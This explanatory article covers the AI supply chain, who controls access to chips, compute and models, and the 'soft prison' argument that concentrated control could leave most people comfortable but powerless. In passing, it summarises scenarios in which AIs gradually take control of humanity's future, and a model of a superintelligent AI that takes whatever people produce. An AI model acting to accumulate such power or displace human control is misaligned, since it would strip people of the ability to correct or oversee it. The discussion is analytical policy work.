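# Control of AI infrastructure and the distribution of AI's benefits

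## What AI infrastructure is and what it means to control it

AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, energy, data and trained models that people need to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. Most people and organisations that use AI own almost none of this infrastructure. They reach it through a phone, a browser or office software, and that software depends on a chain of suppliers. A company, government or person controls a part of the infrastructure if they can grant, price or refuse access to it.

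People disagree about how far such control reaches. If a few controllers hold the parts that everyone else needs, they may also be able to decide who earns an income from AI, who gets cheaper goods because of it, and who gets its knowledge and advice. Whether they can depends on economics, law and politics, and on what each part does and who needs it.

### The supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible, and call the recipient "downstream". Mines and refineries are furthest upstream, followed by the makers of chip-making equipment.

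ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Other firms build the machines that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a review, points out that a plant lacking one essential class of machine cannot compensate by adding more of another. It also cites an OECD finding that making semiconductors can take more than a thousand steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

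A fabrication plant, or fab, uses this equipment to turn blank silicon wafers into circuits. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea run the best-known fabs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars. It also requires expertise that rivals find hard to copy, because a fab is profitable only when enough of the chips on each wafer work.

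Chip designers create the designs that fabs print. Nvidia and AMD design AI processors and leave the manufacturing to others, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. These processors carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix arithmetic inside AI models. Before a chip from the fab can be used, a memory maker supplies fast memory, a packaging plant joins the memory and processor into one unit, and a server maker mounts that unit in a rack with networking gear.

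A data centre houses the racks, links them so that thousands of processors can work on one problem, and supplies cooling and electricity. Electricity is often the limiting factor, and the shortage is often local. A country can have enough electricity overall while the chosen district lacks substations or transmission lines. New power generators in the United States typically wait about five years to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Scarce connections have to be rationed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that Denmark's government proposed in 2026 to replace first-come, first-served connection with a ranking by social priority, under which healthcare could go ahead of large data centres.

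Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out processors in data centres. They commonly charge by the processor-hour or under a negotiated contract with a minimum annual spend. Many AI developers get their compute (the computing capacity used to train and run models) this way.

Developers also need data for the model to learn from. They gather text, images and code, and they pay firms such as Scale AI and Mercor for more, including labels and answers that people write for training.

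A developer can use compute and data to train a model. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

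Most people encounter AI through applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that draft letters in medical record systems. The company behind an application may own no models, chips or data centres.

The industry is more interconnected than this linear description suggests. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Data from one model's users can help improve the next model. For such reasons, Cen and colleagues map the industry as a network with loops. Two companies can also have several relationships at once. In its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which Hindustan Times covered in *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

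An input can be important even if it adds little to a product's cost. Akimitsu explains this with a standard result from production theory. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. So if a metal makes up one-thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1 per cent. But a manufacturer who cannot get the metal cannot make the chip. Gallium, which some chips require in tiny amounts, is an input of this kind. Whoever controls it gains far more leverage from being able to withhold it than from raising its price.

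### Training and inference

Training makes a model. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Inference is running the finished model. When someone submits a question, the computer calculates an answer using the parameters, which are now fixed.

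Training and inference use compute in different patterns. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes training as intense bursts of work that run on tightly connected machines and are hard to move elsewhere. Inference runs continuously, and operators can spread it over many sites if these are close enough to users to respond quickly.

A single inference costs very little, but *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) points out that hundreds of millions of them can cost more than training the model did. Anthropic still spends more on compute for training and research than for inference. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, according to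 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Users of a hosted AI model depend continually on whoever runs it, because each new answer requires inference, a fresh calculation on somebody else's machine. If they lose access, they keep only the answers they have already received, whereas a textbook remains readable after its publisher closes. Developers therefore charge for continued use. Businesses usually pay per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), and subscribers pay by the month. Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay by use.

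The developer also has to keep deciding how much to supply. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for training, research and customers, and says demand exceeds what it has. Tom's Hardware noted that the company does not disclose how it divides the pool.

An open-weight model makes users less dependent on its developer, since they keep a copy of the model. They still need chips and electricity to run it, or a cloud company that supplies both.

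The harm from losing access to a model depends on how far people have arranged their work around it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) gives three signs that a technology has become infrastructure: others organise their practices around it, they need access to it to take part, and they cannot replace it without serious disruption. A clinic that began trying a chatbot last week can drop it much more easily than one that has redesigned its forms and retrained its staff around it.

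### Owning, operating, governing and using

"Controlling" AI can mean owning an input to it, operating that input, having legal authority over the input, or having permission to use it. A different party can hold each of these forms of control at the same time.

The owner of AI infrastructure has legal title to it and can sell or lease it. The operator runs it day to day, scheduling work, holding the passwords and fixing faults. An owner can lose the ability to operate its equipment. Vipra and Myers West described Dutch export rules that barred ASML from repairing certain machines in China, or supplying parts for them, without government approval. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore own such a machine and be unable to keep it running.

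Some of the most prominent AI companies have only permission to use the computing capacity they rely on. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The developers rent it and mostly decide what it does. But when Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

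Legal authority belongs to governments, and more than one may claim it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and set out the principles states use to claim authority. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens inside its borders, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. So if an American company runs a data centre in Kenya, both governments have a claim, and a third may assert one if its residents' data is stored there.

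A claim to AI infrastructure does not amount to control of it. Richardson and colleagues write that a government's ability to compel access to data or restrict the use of the machines depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Cruzes draws a similar line between legal and operational sovereignty. A ministry might hold every formal right over a data centre but be unable to see what the machines are doing.

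### Who could cut off a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lisbon uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to summarise patient records. A software company built the screen that the doctors see. That software reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service offering models from several developers, and the servers stand in Ireland. All of the following could stop the service or alter its terms:

- The hospital's own administrators. AWS shows customers how to write a short policy that blocks every model except those on an approved list.
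- The software company, which could raise its fee, switch to another model or go out of business.
- AWS, which runs the servers. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or the agreement, and the customer does not act within two business days of a notice, it may disable the content. Where it cannot do that, it may suspend the services.
- Anthropic, which owns the model. Customers may have to accept the model seller's licence on top of AWS's own terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and Anthropic's models also require a form before first use.
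- The companies that supply the data centre with electricity and network connections.
- The governments of Portugal, Ireland and the United States, and the European Union, through privacy law, rules for data centres, sanctions or export controls.

The contracts give the larger companies considerable discretion. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern customers who connect to the company directly, let it suspend a customer who breaks its rules, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic may also suspend service if the law forbids it, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's own vendors cuts Anthropic off. A dispute between Anthropic and a vendor could therefore end a customer's service, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. AWS promises a certain level of uptime,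 but its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* excludes downtime caused by AWS suspending the customer under the agreement.

Terms can also change while the service continues. In September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that AWS had removed an explicit reference to the data-processing agreement for transfers to Anthropic but kept the requirement that customers opt in. A hospital that must protect patient records may care as much about such a clause as about the price.

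Companies further upstream can only exert control more slowly. TSMC cannot switch off chips already in the Irish data centre, but if it stopped making new ones, AWS would in time have less capacity to rent, and could charge more or choose which customers to serve first. The hospital can move to another model, but it would have to test the replacement, negotiate new contracts and retrain staff. The longer that takes, the more power the companies it already depends on have over it.

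### Economic and informational benefits

Economic benefits are gains in money or in what money buys. They include wages and profits from producing things with AI, and cheaper or better goods for buyers. If Claude's summaries save a doctor an hour a day, that hour could lead to higher pay, a shorter day, more patients treated, a smaller staff or a larger fee for the software company. The time saved does not determine which of these happens. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* makes the same point about a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. An employer could share such a gain with its workers, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus.

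Informational benefits are gains in what people know or can find out. They include general knowledge, such as how two drugs interact, and advice about a person's own case, such as whether a symptom needs attention. They also include knowledge about AI itself, such as what the models can do, where they fail, what they cost to run, and how their developers decide whom to serve. Outsiders often lack this knowledge about AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that conglomerates such as Google and Meta do not disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units, and in 2023 Vipra and Myers West found that companies increasingly treated the cost of inference as a secret.

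A person can benefit from using AI without earning money from it, or the reverse. A patient may get good free advice from a chatbot and earn nothing from AI, while a shareholder may profit from a model that only the company's own staff can use. Controllers can also affect these benefits in different ways, some harder to notice than others. A hospital will notice at once if it loses its AI summaries or has to pay twice as much for them. If the summaries keep arriving but begin to leave something out, the doctors may not find out for a long time.

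## The soft prison argument, stated in full

A hospital that loses its AI summaries can go back to reading the records itself. The soft prison argument concerns a future in which most people would have nothing to go back to. They would live comfortably but depend on controllers they could neither leave nor hold to account. The argument has five premises:

1. A few controllers hold the inputs that advanced AI needs, and they will go on holding them.
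2. They can therefore set the price, terms and content of everyone else's access to AI.
3. As AI replaces human work, everyone else loses the power to demand a share of what it produces.
4. Controllers may still provide a comfortable living, but they decide how much to provide, to whom and for how long.
5. Living on those terms is a form of confinement.

If all five are true, most people could end up comfortable and confined, even if no one set out to confine them.

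No single person seems to have coined "soft prison" in this sense. The term covers claims that several people have published separately, often with their own metaphors. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2026) writes of a "Daedalian prison", after the mythical engineer trapped in his own labyrinth. An online post, *The perpetual technological cage*, imagines whole countries as captives. In its scenario, the United States or China develops superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task) and stops everyone else from doing so, by force if necessary. Other countries might get limited funding and technology in exchange for cooperation.

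### Control over inputs and access

Herrera calls AI infrastructure a "gatekeeping layer" because whoever controls it influences who can build AI and on what conditions. Varoufakis expects there to be few gatekeepers. A city has one water company because a second set of pipes would be wasteful, and he thinks the same economies of scale favour a handful of giant cloud companies. The blog essay *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that developers make AI more capable by adding compute, data and power. Since few organisations can afford the largest systems, those few might capture all the economic value the systems generate. The essay presents this as a worry about the "default path", not a forecast.

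These are reasons to expect concentration, but premise 1 also requires it to last. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho predicts extreme concentration, provided that advanced AI continues to need heavy investment and proprietary knowledge. Varoufakis thinks part of the industry has already lost its protection from competition, because the free model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 ended Big Tech's hopes of profiting from AI subscriptions. He expects lasting control to come from personal assistants that know their users so well that switching would feel like a divorce.

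Controllers could use their position in several ways. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country critical applications that do much of its mental work. Varoufakis is more concerned with shops that charge each customer a different price, so that nobody can compare, and assistants that can predict which recommendations a user would resist and stop just short of them.

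### The benevolence of the butcher

Premises 3 and 4 appear together in *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay circulating by April 2023. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay argues that self-interest spreads wealth in an industrial economy because owners need workers. Even a machine that multiplies a worker's output a thousandfold produces nothing without the worker. Owners also need customers, and they benefit when their workers are healthy and educated.

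Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the essay's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AGI and all the robots capable of human physical work. These owners could trade with one another in goods made by their machines and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike would achieve nothing, because nobody would want the strikers' labour. A revolt would fail, because robot soldiers would not change sides out of sympathy. Whatever everyone else received would depend on the owners' benevolence. Some owners might be generous, just as some companies now pay more than they have to, but according to the essay they would be exceptions.

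The difference between multiplying labour and replacing it can be written as a formula. The economist Pascal Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, compares several ways in which human labour L and AI labour M might combine to produce output Q. Leaving out capital, they are:

- Fixed proportions: Q = min(L/a, M/b), where a and b are the amounts of each that one unit of output requires. The scarcer input limits output, so extra AI is useless without extra people.
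- Multiplication: Q = A·L^α·M^β, where A, α and β are positive constants. Output is zero without people, and adding AI makes each person more productive.
- Flexible substitution: Q = A·(c·L^ρ + d·M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where c and d weight the two inputs and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. When ρ = 1 the inputs simply add together, and AI can produce everything alone.

Premise 3 holds only if human and AI labour combine in something close to simple addition. Stiefenhofer warns that human wages would fall even in the multiplicative case, as AI became more productive relative to people, but his wage equation implies that adding AI labour raises human wages. Wages would fall in this case only if α shrank, and the model takes α as given. The formulas therefore give the conditions required for people to lose their bargaining power, but they don't show that those conditions will be met.

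A reader of the butcher essay objected that states collect taxes through the threat of force rather than by relying on benevolence, and that citizens can vote on how to spend the money. The reader also argued that the owners depend on the state, since nearly all they have is legal title and the expectation that the authorities will enforce it. The essay's author replied that those institutions rest on mutual need and, if that need disappeared, would last only for a while, out of inertia. Another commenter added that plotting a coup now means recruiting many people, any of whom might inform on the others, whereas an AI army would not.

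The reader had the stronger argument about taxes, which are not charity. But the reply identifies the most important question for premise 3, whether votes and laws would keep their force once the state no longer needed its citizens' work or military service. Another essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives a reason to doubt that they would: democracies share wealth partly because a powerful country needs an educated and fairly independent workforce. Some writers call the loss of that incentive the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil states whose rulers can neglect their citizens.

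### The promise of a comfortable living

Several AI industry leaders have said that people who lose their jobs to AI will be well looked after. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, proposes a "universal high income". This would go beyond universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone that usually covers only necessities. Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* quotes his view that federal cheques are the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI. He thinks they would not cause inflation, because robots would produce goods faster than the government created money.

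Musk repeated the idea to *The Economist* in July 2026 but gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funding or timetable (Barrington, 2026, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*). At the White House that September, he predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone could have better medical care than he does. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

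Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has a different idea, "universal basic provision". Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London's Policy Lab, describes it in a newspaper column as treating access to powerful AI systems and digital services almost as an entitlement. People can spend a cheque with any supplier, whereas free access to a particular company's AI would leave them dependent on that company.

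Hertz objects that such plans share the returns from AI but leave the chips, models and platforms with their current owners. The payment would give people enough to live on but too little to challenge anyone in power. She also asks who would pay people in countries with no leading AI companies, a problem that a cheque from the US Treasury does not solve.

The payer could also attach conditions. *The UBI dystopia* describes a scenario in which politicians are under pressure to say who should not get the money. They start with migrants and convicted terrorists, then move on to people merely accused of joining terrorist groups and parents who refuse to vaccinate their children. The elected government narrows the scheme in this scenario, so paying people through the state would not by itself remove the discretion described in premise 4.

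Controllers also might not provide a comfortable living at all. Carvalho thinks elites would have no incentive to support a UBI once they no longer needed workers. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* takes a guardedly optimistic view, on the grounds that people tend to become better in good circumstances and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all. Even if that is right, the people being looked after would have no remedy if their controller turned out to be an exception.

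### What survives if a premise fails

Premises 1 to 4 describe a situation, and premise 5 is a judgment about it. The argument also needs an unlisted premise that elections, courts and taxes would fail to replace the bargaining power people lose. Someone could accept premise 3 and still reject the conclusion by showing that democratic institutions would make up for that loss.

Suppose first that control of the inputs is brief or widely spread. People could then switch suppliers, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) shows how much that could help. In its model, a superintelligent AI is strong enough to take whatever people produce. If people can flee to another AI, the AIs compete by offering to take less. If they can't, they depend entirely on what the one AI chooses to do. The model is about AIs, but customers of a human controller would benefit from being able to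 leave for the same reason.

Switching helps much less if people have nothing to offer the new supplier. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs competing to work with humans. Competition can give humans the whole value of the cooperation, but that value falls to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, no matter how many AIs there are. Carvalho likewise expects the damage to democracy to occur whether or not the leading companies stay protected from competitors. So if only premise 1 fails, most people could still end up living on transfers, though no small group would control their access to AI.

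Controllers might instead keep the inputs but lose the power to set terms. A regulator could cap their prices and require them to serve everyone, as many governments do with water companies. A few owners would still become very rich, but they could not cut people off or charge whatever they liked.

If human work remains necessary, only a familiar monopoly problem is left. AI might be overpriced and its terms unfair, but workers could strike or bargain for higher wages.

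Premise 4 could be wrong in either direction. Controllers might provide nothing, leaving people destitute, which is worse than a soft prison. Or people might have a right to their income that no controller could take away. They would still be dependent, but their income would be secure.

Finally, someone might accept all the facts but deny that they amount to confinement. *Human-AI Mutualism* includes a version of its model in which people value both consumption and control, meaning the ability to correct the AI. The model assumes that no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control. Anyone who would give up all control for more consumption rejects premise 5, and philosophical theories of freedom differ on whether that would be a mistake. Even so, they would have reason to worry that the comfort might not last.

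### How it differs from other fears

People in a soft prison would have plenty to live on, but no means of keeping it if a controller changed its mind. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* discusses a prediction of poverty instead, in which everyone except the rich becomes unemployable and lives on "welfare scraps". The article rejects this prediction, and notes that most economists and AI experts do too, but warns that a UBI could itself create an underclass.

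*Liberty by Design* warns that a government with superintelligence could become too strong for laws alone to restrain, ending liberty for good. A soft prison could arise without a coup, through lawful purchases, contracts and the gradual disappearance of jobs. The threat of force might still matter, since it would make resistance hopeless.

In a soft prison, power stays with the people and organisations that own and control the AI, and Carvalho asks who would control those people. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a different scenario, in which people keep handing power to AIs until the AIs control the future and humanity probably does not survive for long. Its author expects this even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want, because people would give up the power voluntarily.

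"Techno-feudalism" is a closer relative. Varoufakis uses the term for an economy in which the owners of digital platforms collect "cloud rents", charges they can impose because buyers and sellers have to use the platforms. Billions of users also do unpaid work for the platforms by posting videos and writing reviews. On this account, Big Tech still needs ordinary people for their unpaid work and their spending. Varoufakis predicts that cloud rents will eventually collapse because wages will shrink and people will have less to spend. If he is right, the public keeps some leverage and premise 3 is partly wrong. The butcher essay's 10,000 owners don't depend on the public's spending because they sell to one another.

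In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a comfortable kind of subjection. He feared that democratic citizens, equal to one another and absorbed in their private affairs, would let a central government manage their lives. He called its power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", and compared it to that of a parent who never wants the children to grow up. People would briefly leave their dependence to elect their rulers, then return to it.

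Mild despotism and a soft prison would feel much the same from day to day, but they have different causes. Tocqueville's citizens still work and pay taxes, so their government needs them. They lose the habit of acting for themselves, which he hoped local self-government, voluntary associations and a free press would preserve. People in a soft prison could keep that habit and still have no leverage. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* recalls a 1909 novella by E. M. Forster in which people communicate and learn only through a vast Machine. Vashti is content with this. Her son Kuno longs for sunlight and grass, so he has the independence Tocqueville thought people would lose, but he too lives inside the Machine.

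### A company town and a state pension

In the 1880s the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built a town for his workers near Chicago. His company owned the houses, which were better than most workers could get in the city. When business collapsed in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter and left the rents unchanged. The workers went on strike the next year, and federal troops helped to break the strike. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the housing.

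Pullman's residents lived fairly well at their employer's discretion, as premise 4 describes. But they could look for work and lodgings in Chicago, and their strike cost the company money because it needed their labour. A court could also overrule the company, though too late to help the strikers. The town was therefore not a soft prison, although it might have felt like one to a family with no savings in 1894.

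A pensioner living on a state pension has less economic leverage than Pullman's workers. She has stopped working, so she cannot strike, and no rival state will offer her a better pension. But she has political and legal protections. Published rules fix the amount, she can appeal if the pension office gets it wrong, and she can vote. Because she can hold the payer to account in these ways, she is not in a soft prison.

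That protection has limits. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled against Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had lost his old-age benefits when the government deported him because he had been a member of the Communist Party. The court held that workers who pay into Social Security do not acquire a property right that Congress cannot change.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI take some reassurance from the fact that essentially every developed country makes large transfers, such as pensions, to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. They think such transfers could continue indefinitely, because rich taxpayers support a legal system that makes other rich taxpayers pay. But they concede that people might reasonably hope for a stronger guarantee than one that depends on the wealthy continuing to police one another.

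Today's pensioners also have the support of workers, who make up most of the voters and want a pension of their own when they grow old. If nearly everyone lived on a state income, voters would have an even stronger interest in protecting it, but they would no longer do the work that pays for it. Their income would depend on whether they could still make the owners of the machines pay taxes.

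## How concentrated control is and whether it will last

The soft prison argument assumes that a few controllers hold the inputs to advanced AI and will keep holding them. This is truer of some inputs than of others. One company makes most of the world's advanced chips and five companies own most of the AI compute, but several developers give away models that are only months behind the best.

### Market shares

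TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the revenue of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That revenue includes sales of simple chips for televisions and cars. TSMC has an even higher share of the market for chips with the finest circuits, which the leading AI processors need.

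Competition regulators often summarise a market's shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones, as the five largest foundries show:

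| Foundry | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5 | 5,256.3 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| SMIC (China) | 5.4 | 29.2 |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Total | 90.9 | 5,345.7 |

The remaining foundries share 9.1 per cent, and none has more than 3.2 per cent, so together they add at most 29 points. The index is therefore about 5,350, slightly higher than if two companies split the whole market equally. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission set the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800, down from 2,500 in their earlier guidelines. They use the index to decide which mergers to examine, and a high score does not break any law.

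TSMC's lead has lasted and grown. The six largest foundries have kept the same ranking since the start of 2024, according to *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Samsung had 12.4 per cent of the market in early 2023 and has since lost more than half of that share. SMIC doubled its revenue over the same period, but the market grew about as fast, so SMIC's share stayed between 5 and 6 per cent.

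Chip design is somewhat more open. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* That works out to about 19 per cent of the world total. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, by far the biggest seller. Nvidia also relies on them, since its top four or five customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

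Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If Google has 25 per cent and the other four split the remaining 46 per cent equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is about 1,150, and an unequal split would raise it. US regulators count scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Ownership of compute is far less concentrated than chip fabrication. Across all cloud services, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60 per cent of worldwide revenue in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

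Figures on which models people use are patchier. Some come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), which covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. But between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models. The figures are a year apart, so some of the difference could be a shift in habits, but most of it probably reflects price, because open models are cheap and people pay a lot for the best closed ones. Neither figure covers the many people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly.

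### Why a few companies lead

Training a leading model costs billions of dollars before it has any users. If training costs F, each customer costs c to serve and there are n customers, the average cost per customer is F/n + c. If F is $3 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $30 of the training cost from each, while one with a million customers has to recover $3,000. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies had been able to spend on this scale by the second quarter of 2026, and three of them had gained little from it.

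The cost of training keeps rising because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error L falls in a regular way as the compute C used in training grows. The relationship is roughly L = a·C^(−b), where a and b are constants. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, b was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cuts the error by only about 11 per cent. Small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability, so developers keep paying for the next tenfold increase, and fewer companies can afford each one.

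Size also helps once a model is running. Mozilla recommends at least 64 processors for hosting Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A host needs that minimum however few customers it has. In fabrication, TSMC's scale attracts most of the new business. TSMC received 79 per cent of the revenue that the ten largest foundries added in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).

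Users also supply data that a developer can learn from. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, uses such data to rank agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks). It looks at whether users confirm that a job is finished, complain, or correct the agent, and at whether the agent's commands fail. Its November ranking of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro drew on more than 17,500 sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A developer with a popular product can collect the same signals from many more sessions and train on them, but it is unclear how much this helps. Meta has had billions of users for years, yet Second Thoughts judged in 2026 that it had never produced a leading general-purpose model.

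Long contracts can keep newcomers out while chips are scarce. TSMC's most advanced production lines were running at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts. Newcomers can't use the capacity OpenAI has reserved. The contracts don't always favour the developer, though. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20 per cent of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, but stopped when the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

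Chip and cloud companies also invest in their own customers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia chips, so some of the investors' money comes back to them as sales. A new chipmaker that wanted Anthropic's business would have to offer a good chip and might have to offer financing as well. But these investments also add competitors in AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have challenged Google without money and computing capacity from other large companies.

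### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once others have copies. If such models keep pace with the best closed ones, no developer can control access to AI for long.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight release, it takes the model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by 29 days because no better open model had been released by 3 December.

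The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to any organisation that cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

Raschka's figures show little sign that the gap is closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the leading Chinese open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026). Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

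These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi thought Kimi K3 did better on tests than in practice and guessed that it was about six months behind. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

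Mozilla made a more hopeful estimate using data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the rates may not continue, because catching up with a leader is easier than passing one, especially for a developer that learns from the leader's answers.

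Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up". Some users would hardly notice the lag. If an open model can already summarise patient records well enough, the Lisbon hospital loses little by using it. But a company that competes on software or drug design may find that a rival with the newest closed model is always several months ahead.

People who are free to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home computer's graphics card can hold. Smaller models that people can run on their own equipment score lower. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top one, which scored about 63, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Most people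 who want the strongest open model will therefore rent it from a company with a data centre.

### Distillation, falling costs and new chipmakers

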